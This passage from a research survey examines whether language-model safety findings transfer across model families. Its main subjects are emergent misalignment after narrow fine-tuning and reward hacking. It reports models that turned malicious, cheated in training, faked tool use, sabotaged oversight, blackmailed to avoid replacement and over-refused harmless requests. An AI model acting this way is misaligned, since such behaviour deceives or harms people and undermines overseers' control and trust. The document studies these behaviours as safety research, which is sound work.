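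None of this establishes that the 90 percent figure holds outside Qwen. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but that model also has open weights. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the labs can tell whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the techniques to transfer.

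### The same test on 23 models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), tested Goodfire's result about weak activations more broadly. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Seventeen of the models, from four families, were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
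|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed rose in all four, because the models grew faster than the share shrank. Assuming steady growth across each range, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the number needed by a factor of about 4.5 in Gemma 3 and about 1.7 in Granite.

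These results partly support both sides. Neurons become more selective as models grow, as Goodfire's account would suggest. But a person trying to explain one word from the largest Gemma 3 would have to account for 286,000 active neurons, and a good label for each would not explain how they work together. The post doesn't test whether 90 percent of neurons have one main function, though inneratom-ai plans to.

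### The case for small models

Some of these experiments are practical only on small models. Gurnee and colleagues had to compare nearly 39 billion pairs of neurons to find universal neurons in GPT-2 medium. Explaining a circuit also takes people a long time. According to the Anthropic post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

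AI agents are starting to reduce that labour, as Goodfire's neuron descriptions show, and they make it easier to repeat a study on other models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identified internal representations that Anthropic's models can report on and reason with. In *J-space, open models*, Elie then had an AI agent run six follow-up experiments on open models almost by itself. Elie warns that the designs may not make sense to an expert, so the experiments are better evidence of how little labour such checks now take than of what is inside the models.

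AI agents don't make retraining any cheaper. Sellam and colleagues had to retrain BERT to learn that findings from a single copy could be misleading. Their 25 models took about 43,000 hours of computing on Google's specialised chips, which is expensive but manageable for a company. Anyone can now download all 25 and test a new claim about BERT on each of them. A developer is unlikely to train a frontier model 25 times to find out which of its circuits would reappear.

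## Emergent misalignment from GPT-4o to other model families

Fine-tuning a model costs far less than training one from scratch, so safety researchers can repeat a fine-tuning experiment on many models. They have done this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers first reported it in GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, and within two years had found it in models from at least seven other developers.

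### GPT-4o and insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as insecure. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers asked what it wished for, one answer was that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it.

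Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but had fixed the larger set in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate, although neither set is a fair sample of what people ask chatbots.

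Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and that model showed little of the misalignment. This suggests the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

The original experiments also tested models other than GPT-4o. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed emergent misalignment less often, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked to format its answers as code. The effect also appeared in open-weight models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a Qwen model specialised in programming. The finding therefore started with evidence from two developers' models, unlike many of the claims about training with rewards, which rested on Qwen alone.

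### Closed models that outsiders can fine-tune

Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o only because OpenAI sells that service through its API. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Anthropic and Google don't offer fine-tuning, so GPT-4o was the only closed model they tested. Their study leaves out Claude and Gemini for commercial reasons unrelated to how those models would respond to the training.

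The service also limited what they could learn about GPT-4o. With open models, they saved a copy every five training steps and found that misalignment tended to appear after the model had learned most of the task. Seven training runs on insecure code produced misalignment, and in five of them, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. OpenAI's service provided only the finished model. They tried training GPT-4o on successive portions of the data, but small portions had no measurable effect and large ones skipped past the point where misalignment appeared. Instead, they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 3 percent of the default. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. The result fits the pattern in the open models but can't show when misalignment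 appears in GPT-4o.

OpenAI's researchers did not have these restrictions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health and car maintenance. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini when they rewarded it for bad advice. They then examined GPT-4o's internal activations, which outsiders can't access, and found a feature that was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

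Researchers can look for similar features in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) induced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent. It found that fine-tuning had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in every model it analysed, while weakening features for refusal and empathy. Sarcasm features were also among the strongest that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. However, most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment.

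### Small models trained to misbehave

Models trained on insecure code were often incoherent, which made the effect awkward to study. In 2025, Turner and colleagues instead trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that this produced misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while staying coherent 99 percent of the time.

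The 40 percent is more comparable to GPT-4o's 20 percent than to the 5.9 percent that Quanta Magazine uses. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) indicates that Turner and colleagues used the eight selected questions, as the 20 percent figure does. The models and the training data also differ, so even a doubled rate is weak evidence of which model is more vulnerable.

Turner and colleagues released their deliberately misaligned models, known as "model organisms", and these became widely used. Their set-up encouraged others to work on the same Qwen model. Two papers from July 2026 used only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and both found that part of the original account did not hold for that model.

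*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated, on a Qwen model, the comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. The expected difference appeared in the direction of the first training update, a more sensitive measure, but not in what the trained models wrote. Someone who had studied only this model would have had little reason to think that intent mattered.

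Rao and colleagues examined how easily more training can undo emergent misalignment. OpenAI had reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 percent with 120 examples of secure code. In Qwen, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to be enough. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. OpenAI's result may not have the same cause, since its examples were different, but anyone who repeats the experiment on GPT-4o should check whether answer length affects the result.

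### Two GPT models and two Qwen models

A fairer comparison of families uses the same data and questions for each. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and separate copies on secure code as a control. They asked each version the eight original questions 30 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

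| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered the score in all four models. The control, training on secure code, matters more for Qwen than for GPT. Qwen3-235B lost 32.1 points with insecure code but also lost 11.0 with secure code, so about a third of the fall came with harmless training. Measured against the control, the drop was 51.7 points for GPT-4.1, 28.0 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for Qwen3-235B and 30.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. The two GPT models differ more than GPT-4o differs from either Qwen model, so the size of the effect in one model does not reliably predict its size in another from the same family.

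Some of the difference between the families may come from how they were fine-tuned. OpenAI's service adjusted all the weights of the GPT models, while Costa and Vicente trained the Qwen models with LoRA, a cheaper method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

Costa and Vicente also had every version answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, all four models gave more extreme answers. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 19 percent of the time, which rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The researchers suspected that the models had become worse at representing different characters. They found that Qwen3-235B's internal activity did vary in fewer ways from one character to the next, but they couldn't check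 the internal activity of the GPT models.

### Insecure code on twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest test of the original training data, on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if training on insecure code lowered its score significantly more than training on secure code did. They trained nearly every model twice, with different random seeds.

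Only two of the twelve, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met that standard both times. Three more met it once, so studies that train each model only once may be unreliable. GPT-4o, the model in which Betley and colleagues discovered the effect, also showed it, but only 7.5 percent of its answers to the eight original questions were misaligned, compared with the 20 percent they reported.

Both of the consistently affected open models have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all thirteen models, larger ones tended to show a larger effect (a correlation of 0.67), but that correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, and GPT-4o's size is a third-party estimate because OpenAI hasn't published it.

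When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same twelve models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly more misaligned, so the earlier result of two out of twelve is not enough to conclude that emergent misalignment is rare in open models. Some of the test sentences concern human safety, which is close to the subject of the training, so this is a less demanding test of whether bad behaviour spreads. Truthfulness, tested separately, declined in seven of the twelve. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

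### Same score, different misbehaviour

A single rate also doesn't show what a model does wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was not tested on medical questions.

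They expressed each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gives discriminatory answers 20 percent of the time before training and 60 percent after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. These are the average shifts over the 13 datasets, with three of the eight behaviours shown:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
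|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

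Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar overall scores, but the Qwen model became clearly more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), while the Gemma model became more deceptive and hardly changed in sycophancy. Individual training runs also differed in behaviour. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

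The deception column calls for some caution because the models already gave deceptive answers 46 to 70 percent of the time before training. That left little room for an increase, so the formula turns a small one into a large shift. A rise from 60 to 80 percent counts as 0.5, the same as a rise from 20 to 60 percent, although it adds half as many bad answers.

Insecure code, the data behind the original discovery, produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight original questions in these models, although it increased discrimination by 0.18, which the questions didn't detect. Schreiber and Goldstein also found no consistent effect from insecure code in open models of this size. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility, and their most affected model has only 14 billion parameters. None of their models has more than 70 billion, so their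 results don't show whether very large models are different.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B is surprising, because much of the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from other Qwen models. Qwen3.8-27B may be more resistant, but the training method could also explain the result. The model has an unusual architecture, and LoRA adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models usually increases as a model learns the training examples better. If the same number of training steps teaches some models more than others, a comparison of susceptibility will partly measure how much each one learned. Each result in EMERGE also comes from a single training run.

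### Can researchers predict which answers go wrong?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. On this view, a model behaves worst on questions it already represents as similar to the ones it trained on.

To test this, they recorded the original model's internal activity on each training prompt and took the average. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average:

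distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a greater distance means a less similar prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, so the pattern isn't limited to Qwen.

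The correlation may make individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Their account still helps explain why the rates vary so much, because the same model will produce a higher rate on a set of questions that happens to be closer to the training data.

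They also changed the format of datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into code. Misalignment rates changed by roughly half on average, and advice caused more misalignment than code. This may be why insecure code has caused so much less misalignment than bad advice in open models.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona. When they instructed a model to act evil, its harmful answers showed no relationship with distance. They found no general misalignment direction inside the models. In Olmo, the direction from training on medical advice was similar to the one for financial advice (0.77) but unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

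This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that a toxic persona was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, whether the training data was code or advice. Nadaf's experiment also supports the persona account. Blocking a set of persona-related directions in Qwen2.5-14B during training on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the persona-related directions also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, so it had no narrow lesson to generalize. GPT-4o may work differently from Olmo, or the teams' methods may detect different things. Only OpenAI can run Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o.

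### Reward hacking at Anthropic

All of these models learned from bad examples that researchers had chosen, or from rewards for bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that misalignment could also arise from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training to earn rewards without doing the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the model in that study first learned about possible cheats from added training documents or from its instructions. It then trained on programming tasks in Anthropic's production environments, where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

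This is closer to how a commercial model could go wrong by accident, and it extends the evidence to Claude, which outsiders couldn't train. But researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they couldn't tell whether the result was general. They rebuilt the experiment with two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. They chose Olmo because its public checkpoints let them add the documents at the right point in training.

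When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. When only the documents did, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models failed to. These are the misalignment rates for the Olmo runs with documents:

| Run | Average of six tests (%) | Framing a colleague (%) | Betley and colleagues' questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8 | 65.0 | 2.5 |
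| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0 | 39.0 | 3.5 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3 | 25.0 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7 | 15.0 | 2.7 |

In the first run, the test of whether the model would frame a colleague accounts for about five-sixths of the average. The Olmo 7B results are also less convincing than they look, because a version trained without any opportunity to cheat also became more misaligned. Unlike Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone increased misalignment in two of the four models, before any training with rewards.

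Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried something similar with a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks, and a GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating. Both models scored zero on the main test for emergent misalignment, but they were more likely to pretend they had used tools they didn't have and to sabotage oversight.

The Anthropic study supports the general claim that one bad habit can spread to other behaviour, but it isn't a replication of Betley and colleagues' experiment. Using rewards doesn't explain why the results differ, since OpenAI got broad misalignment in o3-mini by rewarding bad advice. They more likely differ because of what the model learns to do. Advice that harms people is already close to the malicious answers that misalignment tests measure, while cheating on a programming test is closer to deceiving a supervisor.

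### How much of the finding generalised

The basic effect extends beyond GPT-4o. It has appeared in closed and open models, with several kinds of training data and two training methods. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model should assume that narrow training can change the model's behaviour outside the trained task, unless its own tests show otherwise.

The rates don't transfer in the same way. They depend on the model, the questions, the format of the data and the length of training, so 20 percent for GPT-4o and 40 percent for a small Qwen model are results of particular experiments, not properties of the two families. The kind of misbehaviour also varies, so a safety test designed around GPT-4o's villainous answers could pass a model that had mainly become deceptive. Weighting the published rates by how many people use each model wouldn't give a reliable overall figure, because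 outsiders have hardly any comparable measurements of Claude and Gemini, which are among the most used models.

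## Whether AI safety research needs the most capable models

If safety researchers can learn what they need from weaker models, it matters less that outsiders can rarely retrain or inspect the strongest ones. AI developers and their critics disagree about whether weaker models are enough, partly because the answer affects whether anyone can justify building stronger ones for the sake of safety.

### The argument for frontier access

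Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the need to do safety research on frontier systems is a major reason the company exists. It accepted that smaller models might in principle be enough for this research, but thought that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow.

Anthropic also gave four specific reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Researchers need to know how a method's effects change as models grow, because they care mainly about future models. And Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could provide compelling evidence of the danger.

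Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it thought progress on safety would slow dramatically if the most careful researchers worked only far behind the frontier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the same year that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *The Checklist*, a later plan for safety work written from a developer's point of view, similarly treats a shortage of computing power or a missed advance in training methods as a threat to safety research.

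Critics think progress in safety is largely separate from progress in capabilities. On their view, researchers can do much of the important work with theory or with models as old as GPT-2, while stronger models add new dangers and do little to help solve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting frontier development, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that capabilities were running vastly ahead of alignment. A more moderate view is that researchers should do whatever research works on today's models and prepare to repeat it on stronger ones when they arrive, but that nobody should build those models sooner for the sake of safety research.

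Part of the disagreement comes from the word "frontier", which refers to a different set of models every few months. A method like debate needs models with a certain level of ability. Only frontier models may have it at first, but once cheaper models reach it, researchers no longer need frontier access to study the method. Anthropic's argument about near-human systems doesn't expire in the same way. If each generation of models brings new dangers, somebody will always have to study the newest one.

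### Scoring 521 safety contributions

A 2026 study posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, compared the two views with the published record. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 that had appeared in three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each work's central result depended on models that were at the frontier relative to the best model available at the time. It scored 477 of the works and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

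| Score | Meaning | Share of scored works (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no AI model | 12.4 |
| 2 | Weaker models were enough | 52.0 |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9 |
| 4 | The result needed a frontier model | 2.7 |

Of the 477 works, 64.4 percent needed no frontier model, and only 13 could not have reached their main result without one.

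In one well-known experiment, researchers put models in a fictional company and found that many would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The work scored 3 because, although it tested leading closed models, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 also resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of trials of the main scenario. OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, scored 4 because the evidence came from o1, then a frontier model.

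Frontier models mattered more in highly cited work. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3 percent scored 4 and 47.9 percent scored 3. Works with an author at a frontier developer were also more likely to score 4, at 6.1 percent compared with 1.1 percent for others, but those percentages represent only nine works and three works. Even at these companies, nearly half of the published safety work scored 1 or 2.

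The study also recorded which kinds of model each paper used, where this was known.

| Models used | All 330 papers (%) | 93 highly cited papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both open and closed | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Open-weight only | 25.8 | 12.9 |
| Closed only, through an API | 8.2 | 11.8 |

Most of the remaining papers used only a developer's internal models.

These figures are fairly reassuring about whether researchers study open models too much. Only about a quarter of the papers used open models alone, and about one in seven of those was highly cited, compared with nearly one in three of the papers that used both open and closed models. The author concludes that breadth of access distinguishes influential work. However, frontier developers produced 36.3 percent of the works with known affiliations and 52.0 percent of the highly cited ones, so fame and money could account for some of the difference.

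The 64.2 percent figure may also overstate how often researchers tested a finding on both open and closed models. Many safety papers study one model and use another to grade its answers. A team that fine-tunes Qwen and has GPT-4o score the results uses both kinds but doesn't test whether GPT-4o would behave like Qwen.

### Interpretability and evaluations

Scores differed greatly between fields. Of 104 interpretability works, 86.5 percent scored 1 or 2. Of the evaluations, which measure what models can do and how they behave, 62.5 percent scored 3.

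This makes sense given what each field studies. Researchers have to test the newest model to learn whether it can plan a cyberattack, but they can find a circuit in GPT-2.

But the interpretability scores are weaker evidence against Anthropic's view than they look. The scale measures whether researchers needed a frontier model to get a result, not whether the result holds for frontier models. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names needed only GPT-2, so it would have deserved a 2 even if no other model worked that way. The random-reward experiments would also score low, although the effect they found in Qwen models mostly did not appear in others.

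A low score therefore says little about external validity, which was the point of several of Anthropic's arguments.

### How reliable are the scores?

The author hand-labelled ten works to check the language model's scores. The two sets of scores matched on five works and differed by one level on the other five. The language model's score was higher on four of those five, mostly because it counted any measured benefit from a stronger model as grounds for a 3 rather than a 2. If that pattern holds across the dataset, the true share of works that needed no frontier model is higher than 64.4 percent.

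None of the ten works checked involved a score of 4, so the check provides almost no evidence about the 2.7 percent figure. Since 13 of the 477 works scored 4, a random sample of ten would usually include none of them.

A second check scored 100 works under three versions of the instructions. No works scored a 4 under the standard version or a version that leaned against frontier dependence, while five did under a version that leaned towards it. Frontier dependence is therefore rare under all three, but its exact share depends heavily on how the instructions define it. The same language model did all the scoring, so rewording the instructions would not reveal a mistake it made every time.

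Under the standard instructions, a work could score 4 only if it contained evidence that a weaker model would not do; using a frontier model wasn't enough. Researchers with access to the best model often have no reason to test a weaker one, so some works that did need a frontier model may have scored 3. On the other hand, a work could score 4 because nobody had yet tried the method on a weaker model.

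### Missing work

The study's largest problem is that it covers only finished, public work. It misses projects that researchers dropped because no suitable model was available. It also misses frontier developers' unpublished research, where the author expects to find the work that depends most on frontier models.

That missing share may be growing. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six American universities. Drawing partly on press reports, they say companies increasingly keep research findings internal and tie their research teams closely to product teams.

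A short calculation gives an idea of how much missing work it would take to change the result. If *x* is the number of missing works that needed a frontier model, and nothing else is missing, the true share is:

(13 + *x*) / (477 + *x*)

Raising the share of works that needed a frontier model from 2.7 to 10 percent would take 39 missing works of that kind, and raising it to 25 percent would take 142. The figure of 39 seems easy to reach, but 142 is close to the total number of works that frontier developers published in the dataset, about 150, so it would require a great deal of secret or abandoned research. Adding missing works that didn't need a frontier model would lower the share again.

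### Projects that academics gave up

Evidence about abandoned projects has to come from asking researchers. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers from universities and companies. Seven, all academics, said a lack of suitable access could decide whether they pursued a project.

One researcher said their laboratory had chosen other projects to avoid the limitations. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which requires a practical way to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning the largest open models of the time was too expensive and complicated to be an alternative.

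Seven of the 12 researchers also mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One described variable binding, in which a user tells the model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then uses the letters instead. GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism behind an ability in a model that barely had it. Lieberum and colleagues had the same problem at Google DeepMind, where only the largest version of Chinchilla could reliably match a multiple-choice answer to its letter.

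Missing information caused trouble even when researchers could use the model. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never received that training.

They also coded 66 safety papers, collected in April 2023, by how the researchers had reached the models.

| Researchers | Internal access | API | Open models | Several kinds |
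|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Bucknall and Trager's sample of papers, company researchers mostly studied their own models, while academics mostly used open ones. Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so the sample exaggerates the role of internal models in the field. The sample is more useful for comparing types of research. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, compared with five of the 15 evaluation papers.

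Together, the two studies suggest that evaluators need strong models but can often use ordinary access, while interpretability researchers can start with almost any model but need its weights.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

The LessWrong study examines which models finished research needed, while the interviews cover the choices researchers made before they had results. Academics who can't study GPT-4 closely will choose questions they can answer with Llama, and their papers will correctly show that Llama was enough to answer those questions.

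The studies also use "access" in different ways. Several of the interviewees' complaints were about fine-tuning, training data or information about how a developer had built a model. A researcher can lack all of these even for a model that is no longer at the frontier. The LessWrong scale mainly measures capability, so it could miss a field that had capable enough models but too little access to them.

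Since 2023, outsiders have fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and open models have become far stronger. In the LessWrong study, the share of works that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5 percent in 2023 to 1.9 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure represents only five works, so the trend is uncertain. The share could have fallen because open models caught up enough for most purposes, or because researchers stopped attempting questions they couldn't study.

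The interviews are also limited, because twelve people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Nobody counted the projects the interviewees had dropped or judged whether those projects would have produced anything. This evidence suggests that safety researchers seldom need a frontier model to get a publishable result, but that an unknown number of questions about frontier models have gone unstudied.

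### How far behind are open models?

How much researchers lose by working on open models depends partly on how far those models trail closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the gap at just a few months based on benchmark scores, but warned that such scores are an imperfect guide. In late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months.

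A lag of this size weakens the case that safety research needs frontier access, at least for problems that can wait. The researcher who struggled to study variable binding in 2023 could now choose from many open models that handle it easily. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made independent safety research on near-frontier models possible.

But these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use, and developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. Internal use before release and the time it takes to publish a study both add to the delay. Suppose, with invented durations, that a developer uses a closed model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model matches it eight months after that release, and a study of the open model appears six months later. Readers of the study would be learning about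 abilities that the developer's staff had 17 months earlier.

An open model that matches a closed model's scores may still differ from it in other ways. Two models can solve the same problems after quite different training, and the experiments on Qwen and Llama showed how differently models can respond to the same procedure. Researchers who wait a year can get an open model with similar abilities, but they still have to check whether it has the fault they want to study.

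### Harmful orders to a hospital robot

Safety behaviour can differ between models more than capability does. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. It gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

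The median violation rate was 72.8 percent for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7 percent for the 26 closed ones. These are the averages for the main families:

| Family | Weights | Average violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Closed | 13.5 |
| Gemini | Closed | 28.0 |
| GPT | Closed | 36.9 |
| Qwen | Open | 63.4 |
| Gemma | Open | 64.4 |
| Llama | Open | 80.7 |

Someone who tested only open models would have concluded that a typical language model obeys most harmful orders. Their estimate would have been about three times the actual rate for closed models.

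However, keeping the weights private doesn't in itself make a model refuse. The closed GPT-3.5 Turbo had a violation rate of 93.3 percent, worse than most of the open models. It was one of the oldest models in the test, and newer models generally did better, whether open or closed. Among the open models, larger ones also did better. After Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size and release date, an open model's family made virtually no difference, although they compared only four families.

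The open group included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, so the comparison is partly between small and large models. Google's open Gemma models still had more than twice the violation rate of its closed Gemini models. But Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of that difference is due to size. A researcher limited to open models could probably narrow the gap by choosing the largest and newest ones, but wouldn't know how much of it would remain.

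The closed models' caution sometimes extends to harmless requests. When Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent of the harmless versions, compared with an average of 11.9 percent for all models. They also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the results may not match those of products that reason before acting.

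The general pattern fits the impression in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Emergent misalignment is a counterexample. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, the effect tended to be larger in bigger models. Researchers therefore can't treat results from small models as an upper limit on bad behaviour. Those results can overstate or understate the problem in stronger models, and only a test on the stronger models will show which.

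### What outsiders can't observe

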